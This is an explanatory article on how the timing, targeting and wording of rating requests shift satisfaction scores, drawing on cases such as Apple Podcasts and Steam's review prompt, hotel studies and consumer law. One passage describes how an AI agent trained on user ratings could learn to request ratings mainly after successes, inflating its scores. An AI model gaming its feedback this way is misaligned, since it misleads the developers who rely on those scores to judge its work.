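# How the timing and manner of rating requests change user satisfaction scores

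## What a satisfaction rating records and who controls the request

A satisfaction score is a number that summarizes how users judged a product, a service or a piece of work. App stores, online shops, hospitals, call centres and ride-hailing firms all collect such scores. Customers use them to make choices, and some managers use them to set staff pay. Many of the answers behind a score are replies to a rating request, which is any message or pop-up that asks a user for a score or a review. The request policy is the rule that determines which users get the request, when they get it and how it is worded. This policy can change the score a lot even if the service stays the same. It is often controlled by the rated party, which is the person, firm, app or AI agent whose work the users are rating.

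### Apple Podcasts in autumn 2021

In September 2021 Apple opened its own apps to public ratings in the App Store. On 9 October the developer Kosta Eleftheriou pointed out that Apple's podcast player had a score of 1.8 stars out of five. When he pointed to the app again on 17 November, its score was 4.6, as Dzafri (2021) recounts in *Apple Podcasts’ review score went from 1.8 to 4.6 stars*. The number of ratings grew from about 1,000 to over 18,000 in the meantime, according to AppleInsider's *Apple seemingly inflates Podcasts app rating with new review prompt*.

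On 25 October, between the two dates, Apple released iOS 15.1, an iPhone operating system update that added a pop-up asking listeners to rate the podcast player. Apple made no major changes to the player, according to MacRumors' *New Apple Podcasts Rating Prompt Artificially Boosts App Store Score*. A spokesperson told the news site The Verge that the app had begun prompting listeners "just like most third-party apps", using the standard prompt that Apple offers every developer.

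If the first 1,000 ratings averaged 1.8 and all 18,000 averaged 4.6, then the later 17,000 averaged nearly 4.8. The overall average could have risen without any of the original critics changing their minds, because the later raters were much happier and far more numerous.

One innocent explanation for the crowd is that the prompt may have reached contented users. The Verge's report, which Slashdot's *Apple Just Provided the Perfect Example of Why You Can't Trust App* (2021) quotes at length, acknowledged that people who bother to submit reviews tend to be angry, while contented users of a preinstalled app have no reason to visit its store page. If so, the 4.6 rating reflected users' opinions better than the distorted 1.8.

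But many of the new reviewers were writing about a podcast, not the app. Podcast Movement's *Recent Ratings for Apple Podcasts Aren’t What They Seem*, an issue of an industry newsletter, reports that 36 of the 50 newest reviews on 17 November were clearly about a particular podcast. Birchtree's *I Reviewed the Last 100 Apple Podcasts App Reviews and They’re Hilarious* (2021) covers the 100 newest reviews two days later. Forty-one rated a show, all with five stars, and the other 59 rated the app, with an average of two stars.

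The mix-up is easy to understand because shows have their own one-to-five-star ratings inside the app, as Apple's *Ratings and reviews* explains, and Apple advises podcast makers to encourage listeners to leave one. People who had heard hosts ask for ratings for years saw a row of stars while using the app and rated the host. Some audiences made this mistake more often than others. Birchtree found no misdirected reviews among 300 reviews of three players that enthusiasts favour (Overcast, Pocket Casts and Castro), compared with 4% for Spotify and 31% for a mass-market player named The Podcast App.

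These counts are small and informal, they disagree with each other (72% against 41%), and they cover only people who wrote reviews. Birchtree's hundred reviews average about 3.2 stars, far below the 4.8 that the newcomers as a whole must have given. Unless that hundred was unusual, people who tapped a star and wrote nothing gave much higher ratings than people who wrote reviews. Nobody outside Apple can tell what they had in mind. As 9to5Mac observed, some may have loved the app, some may have meant to rate the podcast, and some may just have wanted to dismiss the prompt; nor did anyone know whether Apple was prompting all listeners or only the most devoted. Tsai (2021), in *Reviewing Content Instead of the App*, later added a report from The Verge's Sean Hollister that the score had climbed to 4.9 by February 2022, with no update to the app in the nearly three months since his first story.

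### From an experience to a score

After interacting with the rated party, a user may receive a rating request, which they can answer or ignore. Users who answer pick a number, and the platform combines these numbers into a satisfaction score.

It can be unclear when an interaction has ended. *Measuring user satisfaction*, part of the UK government's guidance for digital services, gives the example of Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone. A claimant finishes the online form long before learning whether the claim has succeeded, so a rating at the end of the form covers the form but not the decision. Under the guidance, services should therefore collect another rating once the decision arrives. They should also seek feedback from people who drop out halfway, who never see a survey on the last page.

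Control over the request is often divided. On Apple's devices, the developer chooses when and where in the app to ask, the operating system shows the prompt to any one user at most three times in 365 days, and users can turn such prompts off permanently, according to Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews*. Apple's sample code waits until a person has completed a three-step process at least four times, a number Apple calls arbitrary. Apple's reason for waiting is that experienced users give better feedback. That may well be right, but someone who gives up in irritation after the first attempt never sees the prompt, though they can still leave a rating on the app's page in the store.

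A selection effect changes the average score because different people, or different experiences, get rated. It can occur when the rated party or the platform decides whether to ask for a rating, and again when the user decides whether to answer. A measurement effect occurs later, when the user picks the number, and the same person gives a different score for the same experience because of the moment, wording or pressure of the request. An example is a listener who gave the Podcasts app five stars when the prompt appeared during a favourite show, but would have given it two on its store page.

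Apple Podcasts' ratings very probably reflected both a selection effect and a measurement effect, though nobody has measured how much each contributed. Asking a wider range of users, or giving more weight to groups that seldom reply, can reduce the selection effect, but the measurement effect would remain even if every user answered.

The way a platform combines ratings also affects the score. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, a study of the review prompt on the games store Steam, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) distinguish the input side of a rating system (whom the platform asks, and when) from the output side (how it turns reviews into a number and a label). They note that research has concentrated on the input side. On the output side, Apple's App Store keeps a separate score for each territory, and a developer can reset it when releasing a new version (Apple, *Ratings, reviews, and responses*).

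### The common measures

The star average is the simple mean of the star ratings, so a four-star review lowers the score of any app averaging above four. *App Store Reviews are Busted* (Godier, 2026) describes this from a developer's perspective, noting that once an app is at 4.1, even a four-star review from someone who calls it their favourite app lowers its score.

Other organisations report the share of top scores, called the "top-box" score. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, does this in HCAHPS, its national survey of hospital patients, where the overall rating is the percentage of patients who answer 9 or 10. CMS's *Response to comments* records a request to replace this percentage with a mean. A customer satisfaction score is usually the percentage of users who say they are satisfied. *Using performance data to improve your service* asks UK government services for that percentage,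 and *Data you must publish* also asks for the number of users who gave each of five answers, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied, which lets anyone calculate a different measure.

The Net Promoter Score is based on a single question, "How likely are you to recommend us to a friend or colleague?", with answers from 0 to 10. Bain & Company's *Measuring Your Net Promoter Score* defines it as the percentage of promoters (9 or 10) minus the percentage of detractors (0 to 6), which gives a range from −100 to 100. People who answer 7 or 8 count only toward the total number of respondents.

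How much a request policy can raise a satisfaction score depends on the measure used. Suppose 100 customers would answer honestly on a scale of 0 to 10, with 40 giving a 10, 40 an 8 and 20 a 5. The table compares these honest answers with two distortions. The first is a measurement effect, in which the wording of the request turns each 8 into a 9. The second is a selection effect, in which the 20 customers who would give a 5 never receive a request.

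| Measure | Honest answers from all 100 | Each 8 becomes a 9 | No request to the 20 unhappy customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.2 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Share of top scores (9 or 10) | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Share satisfied (7 or more) | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Net Promoter Score | 20 | 60 | 50 |

Nudging customers to rate one point higher barely changes the average, but it doubles the share of top scores and triples the Net Promoter Score, because both depend on a cut-off that the nudged customers have just crossed. The nudge does not change the share of satisfied customers, but leaving out the unhappy ones raises it to 100%.

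Real surveys show shifts of this kind. CMS long adjusted hospital scores for how the survey reached patients, after experiments in which people gave more positive answers by telephone than on paper. For patients discharged before January 2023, CMS's *HCAHPS Survey Mode Adjustment* subtracted 8.6 percentage points from the top-box score for quietness and 2.0 points from the overall rating if a hospital surveyed only by phone. The call came after the stay, so it could not have changed how quiet the ward was. Most of that gap is presumably a measurement effect, though people who answer the phone may also differ from those who return a paper form.

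Bain & Company's *Creating a reliable metric*, by Fred Reichheld and Rob Markey, reports a larger gap. A restaurant chain wanted to know how loyal customers were to a business it might acquire. Interviewers who questioned customers as they left the restaurants got a Net Promoter Score of almost 40. A later team emailed a broader sample and got −39. Selection and measurement both changed, so the example cannot show which change affected the score more.

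Invented figures show how selection can change a score even when every respondent answers truthfully. A company hears from 20% of its customers, of whom 60% are promoters and 10% detractors, so it reports a score of 50. Suppose the buying habits of the other 80% suggest 10% promoters and 50% detractors, a score of −40. The score for all customers is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−40) = −22.

### Ratings that nobody asked for

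People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to give feedback than people with moderate ones, which *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) calls self-selection bias. Ratings that users give without a request are therefore not a neutral baseline. Reviewing takes effort, and people whose experience was roughly what they expected have little reason to do it. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) calls this underreporting and adds a second bias, which is that customers are mostly people already inclined to like the product. Together, the two biases help produce the "J-shaped" pattern common on review sites, with many fives, a smaller cluster of ones and few ratings in between.

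*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) directly compares unsolicited and solicited ratings, using 238,809 reviews of 27,574 products from four large online retailers. Each review was labeled by whether the reviewer had come to the website unprompted or followed a link in an emailed request. Unsolicited ratings averaged 3.88 stars and solicited ones 4.3. Most of the difference lay at the two ends of the scale, where unsolicited reviews had more one- and two-star ratings and fewer fours and fives.

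Selection is a natural explanation, since dissatisfied customers have more reason to speak up unasked, but it is not a complete one. Reviewers on the website could see existing reviews, whereas the emailed link led to a page without them. Unsolicited ratings also drifted down as a product collected more reviews, while solicited ratings stayed level. Askalidis and Malthouse take this as support for some social influence alongside selection. The groups also differed in that almost all the confirmed buyers were in the emailed one.

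The data don't show that 4.3 is the true figure either, because it leaves out customers who ignored the email, just as the website's rating leaves out those who didn't post a review. A broad request does seem to bring in more customers with moderate experiences. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which solicitation had this effect and made the distribution of ratings more representative. But solicited reviews may be less detailed, since they averaged 160 characters, compared with 300 for unsolicited ones.

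### When the rated party sets the policy

All this assumes that requests go out to buyers more or less indiscriminately, but a rated party that controls the request has no particular reason to send it that way. Reichheld and Markey describe a call-centre manager who arranged for the survey to go only to customers whose cases had ended in their favour, so the score could rise without agents handling any call better. If a claim took several calls to settle, only the last call led to a survey, and customers whose claims the centre denied received none.

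That manager was manipulating the scores, but milder versions of the tactic are common advice. Apple tells developers to ask when users are most likely to feel satisfied with the app, such as after completing a task or a level. One can defend this timing as polite because it avoids interrupting people, but it still favors the moments when users are happiest.

Ratings of an AI system may also change the system itself. Developers record users' reactions to a chatbot's replies, such as stars, thumbs or emoji, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies receive higher predicted approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes Meta doing this with the "Love" reaction, and real users gave the chatbots trained this way more of those reactions.

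Any selection or measurement effect in users' reactions passes into the reward model, and from there into the chatbot's behaviour. If an AI agent also controls its own rating requests, training can change when and how it asks. If requests just after a solved problem bring in fives and requests after a failure bring in ones, training on those scores will tend to strengthen the habit of asking after successes, even if nobody intended this and the agent has no plan to deceive. If two agents did equally good work, the one that asked more selectively would score higher, and a developer who trusted the scores would wrongly conclude that its work was better.

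## Deciding whom to ask

A rated party can send rating requests to every user, only to those still using the product after a while, or only to those it expects to be pleased. Each policy can produce a higher score than unprompted ratings would, but the policies leave out different people, so a higher score may be more accurate under one and less accurate under another.

### Asking everyone

The usual explanation for the many extreme ratings among unprompted reviews is that people enjoy sharing extreme experiences more than ordinary ones. Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin (2019), in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?*, suggest that timing also matters. Each day after a holiday, some travellers write their review, while others forget about it or turn to more urgent tasks. If travellers with moderate experiences drop out faster, most of the people still likely to write a week later had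 a wonderful or terrible time.

In their model, each traveller still in the pool writes a review on a given day with probability r, and each one who doesn't write drops out with probability φ. If the pool starts with N travellers, the expected number of reviews on day t is N × r × [(1 − r)(1 − φ)]^(t − 1). A request email brings the dropouts back, so the pool then contains everyone who has not yet written a review.

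An invented example illustrates how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 travellers had an extreme experience and 1,000 a moderate one, and each has a 2% chance of writing a review on any day. Every day, 10% of the remaining extreme group and 30% of the remaining moderate group drop out. Without an email, day six would bring about 11 extreme reviews and 3 moderate ones. With an email at the end of day five, it would bring about 18 extreme reviews and 19 moderate ones. The extreme share of that day's reviews would fall from 78% to 49% without any change in opinion.

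The two rival explanations predict no such fall. If extreme experiences were simply more common, or if people were more willing to write about them, the email would bring back at least as large a share of extreme reviewers as before. (For willingness to write, this holds only if few people write on any given day. In the experiment below it was under 1%.)

Brandes and colleagues tested the model with a large European travel portal in the summer of 2017. The portal randomly assigned returning customers to receive their first request one, two, five or nine days after the trip, so the researchers could compare customers who had received the email with those who had not on the same day after travel. On the first day, 55% of reviews from the emailed group were extreme, compared with 61% from customers not yet emailed. The portal used a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted 1, 2, 3 and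 6 as extreme. Counting 3 as extreme is debatable, but the result held when they counted it as moderate.

The email reduced the shares of both the lowest and highest ratings. In most comparisons these changes offset each other, so the average rating stayed the same and did not show the email's effect.

The email might also have led the same people to give more moderate ratings, which would be a measurement effect. Each customer gave only one rating, so the experiment could not rule this out directly. Brandes and colleagues instead compared the text of reviews with the same star rating. Reviews written after the email were shorter but contained more emotional and positive words, which is evidence against the email having dampened people's feelings.

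Many customers also don't respond, even when a company asks all of them. The portal sent several reminders, yet only 18.6% of the 189,842 bookings led to a review. Sending the first email after nine days instead of one lowered the share of customers who left a review from 20% to 17%.

Brandes and colleagues could see only the opinions that customers posted. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions and Increase Their Representativeness*, could compare posted reviews with a private measure of satisfaction that included guests who never posted. A hotel group surveyed its guests privately, then invited a random fraction of those who answered to post a public review on its website.

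Very dissatisfied guests were the most likely to post without a request, followed by very satisfied ones. A request made every group more likely to post, and it had the largest effect on guests with moderate experiences. Extreme opinions were still overrepresented in solicited reviews, but less than in unsolicited ones. Solicited reviews therefore better reflected how guests' opinions varied, but they overstated the average private rating by as much as unsolicited reviews did.

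Guests who saw the hotel's existing average while writing also shifted their own ratings towards it. Here, this made the public ratings more representative because it made some extreme ratings more moderate, although researchers usually treat such a shift as a bias.

The hotel group first introduced its requests at a random subset of hotels, so Karaman could also check their effect on TripAdvisor reviews. One-star reviews of those hotels became less common there, apparently because some unhappy guests complained on the hotel's own site and didn't also post on TripAdvisor. A company could therefore ask every customer for a review, publish every review it receives, and still look better on the independent site where travellers compare hotels.

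Karaman's baseline is also incomplete because it includes only guests who answered the private survey, but it is still much better than anything the other studies in this section had.

Rewards can also draw in people with moderate opinions. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2021) found that Glassdoor ratings from people who received an incentive were less extreme than voluntary ones.

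In the retailer data that Askalidis and Malthouse analysed, ratings that followed an emailed request were clearly higher than unprompted ones, but neither hotel experiment shows a similar rise in the average. One possible reason is that the retailers did not choose at random which reviewers to email, so the two groups differed in other ways. Another is that the gap depends on how many reviews a product already has. In their regression, each additional review lowers the expected unprompted rating by 0.0125 stars, while emailed ratings stay level, so the gap grows from about 0.39 stars for a product's first review to 0.62 for its twentieth.

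Askalidis and Malthouse also compared a retailer's reviews from the three months before it started sending emails with those from the three months after. Neither the number of unprompted reviews nor their ratings changed noticeably, so the emails seem to have brought in buyers who would otherwise not have written a review. The later journal version, *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems*, therefore suggests inviting a random sample of verified buyers.

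### Asking those who have stayed

Many apps and games ask for a rating only after a certain amount of use, which leaves out people who gave up early.

The most detailed evidence comes from the games store Steam. On 30 October 2019 its owner, Valve, released a version of the Steam client that asks players whether they would like to review a game they recently played. Across the store, reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. Valve does not publish how long someone must play before the question appears. Chen and colleagues worked this out from 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games, using the playing time that Steam shows for each reviewer when the review was written.

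After the launch, players wrote 11,163 reviews at 180 minutes of play and 2,316 at 179 minutes. Before the launch, the two figures were 3,390 and 3,255. The ratio of reviews written in the half hour above the three-hour mark to those written in the half hour below it was 0.97 before the launch and 4.25 after. When Chen and colleagues searched for the largest jump in random halves of the games, they found it at 180 minutes all 40 times.

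To isolate the effect of the prompt, Chen and colleagues compared Steam reviews above and below three hours of play, both before and after the October 2019 launch. A reviewer on Steam either recommends a game or doesn't, so the score is the percentage of positive reviews. This score jumped by 0.8 percentage points at the three-hour mark before the launch and by 7.4 after it, and they attribute the 6.6-point difference to the prompt. Either comparison alone could reflect other causes. Opinions across the store may have changed after the launch, but a general change would have raised the score on both sides of the mark. Players who continue past three hours may like the game more anyway, but a gradual rise in satisfaction with playing time would not produce a sudden jump.

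Steam does not label prompted reviews, so Chen and colleagues estimated by subtraction how positive the added ones were. For every review just below the three-hour mark, there were 4.25 just above it. If one of those 4.25 would have arrived anyway, with the same 85.9% chance of being positive as the reviews below the mark, the other 3.25 must have been 96.4% positive to give the observed total. Other assumptions about the voluntary reviews give figures between 94% and 99%.

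Reviews from players with less than two hours of play were only 78% positive in the same period. The prompt reached few of these players. In 271 games with enough reviews in both periods, positive reviews per day rose 2.8-fold and negative reviews rose 1.25-fold.

Whether this damaged the score depends on how people use it. It did little harm at first to the score's usefulness for choosing between games. Chen and colleagues compared players' scores with those on Metacritic, which averages professional critics' ratings. With 50 reviews sampled per game, the rank correlation was 0.42 before the launch and 0.41 after. The correlation was weaker by 2021–22, especially with 200 reviews per game, where it had dropped from 0.42 to 0.35. But critics mostly review games at release, so some of that drop may reflect later changes to the games.

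The score became much less useful for detecting changes in opinion of a game. Chen and colleagues compared later reviews with those written in the first two hours of play, before the prompt appears. Before the launch, a 10-point monthly fall in the score from these early reviews was associated with a fall of about 7.3 points in reviews written at three to four hours. After the launch, the associated fall was only 1.8 points. For reviews written at two to three hours, just before the prompt, it was 8.1 points before the launch and 6.4 after.

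Steam also assigns labels such as "Very Positive" to scores, using fixed percentage cutoffs. Chen and colleagues applied those cutoffs to the reviews on each side of the threshold and counted how often the label dropped in months when the early score had fallen by at least 10 points. For reviews just above three hours, the label dropped in 42% of such months before the launch and 12% after. For reviews just below, it dropped in 47% before and 41% after. There were only 72 such months before the launch and 32 after, so these percentages are rough, and the difference between the two sides could be due to chance.

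About half of the lost movement is arithmetic, because a prompt that lifts scores towards 100% also makes them fall less for the same proportional rise in complaints. If complaints double while praise stays the same, a game with 80 positive and 20 negative reviews goes to 80 and 40, and its score falls from 80% to 67%. A game with 95 positive and 5 negative reviews goes to 95 and 10, and its score falls only from 95% to 90.5%.

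The other half comes from the added reviewers, whose ratings fall less when opinion worsens. In the worst fifth of months for each game, 81.4% of reviews at two to three hours were positive, compared with 88.1% in other months. The added reviews were 96.1% positive in the worst months and 97.0% positive in the others. After allowing for the arithmetic above, the added reviews shifted about half as much as voluntary ones.

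The large number of reviews makes up for most of the information lost to the prompt. A percentage based on 200 reviews fluctuates less by chance than one based on 50, so a smaller movement can be meaningful. Chen and colleagues checked how closely the reviews on each side of the threshold tracked the early score. When they drew just 20 reviews a month from each side, the correlation fell by 0.09 more above the threshold than below it. With all the reviews included, it fell by only 0.03 more, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. The interval around that estimate includes a fall of 0.13, about a third of the original correlation, so a real loss remains possible.

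An alarm set before such a prompt needs resetting afterwards. In the researchers' reconstruction of Steam's public 30-day score, an alarm triggered by a five-point fall caught 34% of the bad months before the launch and 5% after. A more sensitive alarm catches more bad months but also raises more false alarms.

All of this concerns changes in what new players think, rather than failures in the game itself. Chen and colleagues separately collected 143 episodes in which developers had admitted to a failure, such as an outage or lost progress. The early score did not fall during these episodes, but the score based on all reviews did, by 1.0 point before the launch and 2.9 points after, relative to quiet periods in the same games. Such failures make people complain, and the prompt had added fewer complaints than praise, so the failures still showed up in the score based on all reviews. Only 25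 usable episodes came after the launch, so this evidence is encouraging but not strong.

The design has other weaknesses. The three-hour trigger is an inference, though a convincing one, and nobody outside Valve knows which players saw the question. The players who review just above three hours are not the same people who review just below, so the study shows how the mix of reviews changed, not how a prompt changes any one player's answer. Some of the added reviews may have come from players who would otherwise have written later, although reviews at longer playtimes also increased. The detailed data cover popular games and end in January 2021.

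Chen and colleagues expect a similar pattern wherever a prompt reaches people who stayed, including rating prompts in apps and feedback buttons on AI assistants, but they have no data from those settings. As alternatives, they point to the Epic Games Store's practice of asking randomly selected players who have played for more than two hours, and to asking people who have recently stopped playing. Epic's method still misses players who quit before two hours.

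### When a higher score is more accurate

Some researchers say that asking users for ratings corrects a biased score, while others say it inflates the score. Both can be right, because the effect depends on which users receive the request.

Suppose 10 of 100 customers are furious and would give one star, 60 are content and would give four, and 30 are delighted and would give five. The true average is 4.0. Without a request, 5 furious, 3 content and 6 delighted customers write reviews, which average 3.4. If a request gets the same proportion of every group to answer, the score rises to the true average of 4.0. If the furious customers have already left and the request gets the same proportion of the other two groups to answer, the score rises to 4.3. A company that sees only the average will see an improvement in both cases.

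Collecting more ratings does not solve the problem either. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of the research, points out that more reviews reduce random noise but may increase a bias in the average. With 10,000 customers in the same proportions, the second request would still give the wrong answer, 4.3, but with less uncertainty.

A study of TripAdvisor shows how hard it can be to tell correction from inflation in practice. TripAdvisor introduced a programme that let hotels collect reviews from guests after their stay, with help from approved technology partners. In *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the reviews of hotels that joined, using a matched set of hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia. This helps to rule out the possibility that the hotels had simply got better, since better service should have raised their Expedia ratings too.

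Hotels that joined received 34.3% more reviews, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars, according to the researchers' summary in HKUST Business Review. Smaller, cheaper and lower-rated hotels gained the most. The researchers describe the ratings as inflated, which may be true, but the reported figures don't establish it because there is no record of what guests who didn't leave reviews thought. A low-rated hotel might gain more because angry guests had made its old score unfairly low, or because it had more reason to be selective about which guests to ask.

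The evidence that the reviews became less useful is stronger. Solicited reviews were 16.9% shorter than unprompted ones and tended to praise the staff or the quality in general terms, while unprompted reviewers described the breakfast, the parking or the internet speed. The number of unprompted reviews also fell by 15.5% after a hotel joined. Gao and colleagues argue that people who had seen reviewing as a favour to other travellers lost interest once it became a reply to a company's request. In support, they report that people who had never written a solicited review cut back more than similar users who had. They say their data do not support the more obvious explanation, that people who would have written anyway just used the link in the email.

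Askalidis and Malthouse found no such drop at their retailers. The results may differ because their study covered only the three months after the emails began, or because people who review hotels on TripAdvisor feel more like part of a community than retail customers do. It would be unwise to assume that requests have no effect on voluntary reviews.

### Asking only those likely to be pleased

A usage threshold leaves out many unhappy people even if nobody intends it to. In screening, which businesses often call review gating, the rated party deliberately asks for ratings only where it expects good ones. Karaman avoided data from TripAdvisor's own request service for this reason, citing a 2018 report in The Guardian that some hotels used the service to contact only guests they thought would be positive.

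A common form of screening starts with a question such as "Are you happy with us?" Customers who tap "yes" go to a public review page, while those who tap "no" go to a private feedback form or a message promising a follow-up. Only the customers who tap "yes" are therefore likely to affect the public score. Google's rules for its in-app rating prompt forbid this kind of preliminary question.

Unhappy customers often want a refund or a repair more than a chance to write a review, and a private form can get them help sooner. A company can offer this help and still show everyone the link to the review page, since hiding the link does nothing to solve the customer's problem.

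Screening can be even simpler by telephone if call-centre staff decide whom to transfer to the satisfaction survey. They can transfer a caller who has just thanked them and let an angry one hang up. A company working from past purchases has to guess what score a customer would give, but an employee who has just listened to a caller for ten minutes has a very good idea. The employee also has a reason to use that knowledge if their pay depends on the score. The results alone don't show whether a customer with no score declined the survey or was never offered it. The manager in the previous section achieved much the same thing with a rule that only customers whose cases had ended in their favour would be surveyed.

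When a business asks only the customers it expects to rate it highly, its score is biased as well as incomplete, and the bias grows as the business gets better at predicting ratings. A hotel that guesses at random which guests were happy will get roughly the same average as one that asks everybody, while one that always guesses correctly will get almost no bad reviews, however many guests it disappoints. Two hotels with the same score may therefore differ in how well they treat their guests or in how well they predict which guests were happy.

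### What the law covers

Consumer law is stricter about hiding bad reviews than about failing to ask for them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and a specific rule on reviews.

The FTC used the general ban against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova, which agreed in January 2022 to pay $4.2 million. According to the FTC, the company's review software automatically published four- and five-star reviews on its website and held back lower ones for approval. The FTC alleged that between late 2015 and November 2019, Fashion Nova never approved hundreds of thousands of those lower reviews. The company settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The case concerned reviews that customers had already submitted, so it did not test whether a shop may ask only its happiest customers for reviews.

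The specific rule, the Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials, took effect on 21 October 2024 and allows the FTC to seek civil penalties for knowing violations. Among other things, it prohibits businesses from:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- offering a reward on condition that a review is positive, or that it is negative
- publishing certain reviews by company insiders without disclosing the connection
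- presenting a review site that they control as independent
- using groundless legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a negative review
- claiming or implying that the reviews on their site are most or all of those submitted, while hiding some because they are negative.

Choosing whom to ask is not on this list. A company that asks only satisfied customers but publishes every review it receives does not break the part of the rule on hidden reviews.

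The general ban may still apply. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, include an example that closely matches the "Are you happy with us?" question. A seller asks all recent buyers for feedback, then invites the very pleased ones to post public reviews and only thanks the rest. The FTC says this may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise have been. It says inviting all recent buyers would be acceptable, even if the seller said it hoped for positive reviews. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the law but are not themselves binding.

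The rule on reviews also applies only to published reviews, including star ratings without text. It therefore does not cover a call centre that keeps angry callers out of an internal survey. If the company advertised the result as its customers' satisfaction rate, however, the general ban on deception could apply to the advertisement.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has regulated reviews in the United Kingdom since 6 April 2025. It bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews or reviews that conceal an incentive. It also bans publishing reviews, or information based on them such as an average rating, in a misleading way, which includes leaving out negative reviews while publishing positive ones. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake ones off their sites. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up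 to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

The Act's list of banned review practices does not include selective asking either. But a business that invited only satisfied customers and then presented their average rating as the opinion of its customers in general would still risk breaking the Act, which separately prohibits misleading consumers in ways that affect their decisions. Sending the same invitation to every customer, or to a random sample, would reduce that risk.

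## Deciding when to ask

A company that asks every customer for a rating still has to choose when to ask. Online shops and travel sites often wait a fixed number of days after the purchase or trip. Many apps instead ask at a success moment, just after the user has achieved something, such as finishing a level or solving a problem.

### Success moments

Apple advises asking for ratings when users are most likely to feel satisfied, which in effect means at moments of success. Google's *Integrate in-app reviews (Kotlin or Java)* similarly gives the end of a game level as an example of a good time to ask.

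Both companies also want developers to avoid interrupting users. When Google (2020) launched its rating prompt, it told developers not to show it in the middle of a task, because the prompt takes over the screen. Apple's sample code waits two seconds after the user completes a task, in case they are about to move on to something else.

Asking for ratings at moments of success, such as finishing a level, misses users who never get that far and everyone else's bad sessions. Both are selection effects. If the pleasure of finishing also makes people rate more generously than they would an hour later, the timing has a measurement effect too.

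### What the app stores allow

The table lists the main rules for rating prompts on Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple's rules come from its *App Review Guidelines*, last updated in February 2026, its technical page *RequestReviewAction*, and its design guidelines, which the technology writer John Gruber (2026) quotes. Google's rules come from its developer documentation and its policy page *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs*.

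| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| How often the prompt can appear | Three times in 365 days if the person has not rated the app on that device. After a rating, only in a new version and more than 365 days later | Google sets a quota, which can change. A second request within, say, a month may show nothing |
| Advice on repeat requests | Wait at least a week or two, and until the person has used the app more | Do not prompt excessively |
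| Design | Apple's own prompt only. Custom review prompts are banned | Google's own card, unaltered and with nothing on top of it |
| Questions beforehand | The rule on review prompts does not mention them | Banned before and during the prompt |
| Pressure and rewards | An app must not make people rate it to get access to features | No forced ratings, deceptive pop-ups or rewards |
| What the app learns | The documentation describes no answer passed back to the app | Neither whether the user left a review nor whether the prompt appeared |

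Apple banned custom rating prompts in June 2017, according to MacRumors' *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API* (2017). Under the ban, developers cannot choose the wording of the request.

Google's ban on preliminary questions covers both opinions ("Do you like the app?") and predictions ("Would you rate this app 5 stars?"). Apple's rule might allow developers to screen users with such a question, but Apple also prohibits manipulating reviews and could treat screening as manipulation.

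Frequency limits protect users from pestering, but they also give developers a reason to choose carefully when to ask. If a user will see the prompt at most three times a year, a developer won't want to use one of those chances just after a crash. Google gives similar advice because of its own quota, telling developers to target "the best possible moment".

The app does not receive the user's response, so a developer cannot match a five-star rating to the moment that produced it. The developer can still move the prompt in a new version and see how the public average changes. A company that runs its own survey can record both the moment and the score, so it can find the most favourable moments much faster.

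The limits may not always work. The makers of IDOS, a Czech timetable app, complained in a post headed *Urgent* on Apple's developer forum that users kept seeing Apple's prompt, and estimated that dozens of negative reviews mentioned it. Another developer's post, *requestReview() prompting repeatedly*, described a user who saw the prompt roughly every day, even after leaving a rating. Apple had not confirmed a fault in either thread, and the cause could lie in the apps. One reply to the IDOS developers recommended that the app keep its own count and stop asking. Apple's design guidelines warn that repeated requests can worsen people's opinion of an app.

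### What developers report

Neither Apple nor Google gives figures for how much asking at a success moment raises ratings, and developers' own accounts are informal. *When to Ask for App Ratings* (Hall, 2025) describes a change to the exercise app 7 Minute Workout, which had long asked for ratings after a workout. Its developers moved the request to the end of onboarding, the introductory screens for new users, where an app has the most people to ask. Ratings then came in much more slowly.

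If more people reached the end of onboarding than finished a workout, those who had just exercised must have been far more willing to respond, unless something else changed at the same time. That is useful to a developer who wants more ratings, but Hall gives no star averages, so it is unclear whether the score rose or fell. In another post, Appbot, the review-tracking company Hall co-founded, puts the app's average at over 4.8 stars, which would leave little room for better timing to raise it. Appbot also sells a tool for measuring the effect of rating prompts, so it benefits if developers believe that timing matters.

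Even with star averages, comparing new users with people who have just exercised would not separate the effect of the moment from differences between the two groups. A controlled test would take users who have all just finished a workout and ask a random half of them for a rating immediately and the other half two days later, whatever they were doing then. If similar shares of both halves answered and the immediate group gave higher ratings, the moment would be the likely cause. A developer could run this test with a private survey, but not easily with the app stores' prompts, because the developer can't see which user gave which rating.

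### Weekends

The data on days of the week are far better. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared weekday and weekend ratings in almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Glassdoor. Weekend reviews averaged 0.04 stars lower on a five-star scale. Ratings were significantly lower at weekends on 26 platforms, slightly higher on five, and not significantly different on two. Among the 26, the gap ranged from 0.01 stars on Amazon to 0.33 on kununu, a German site where employees rate their employers.

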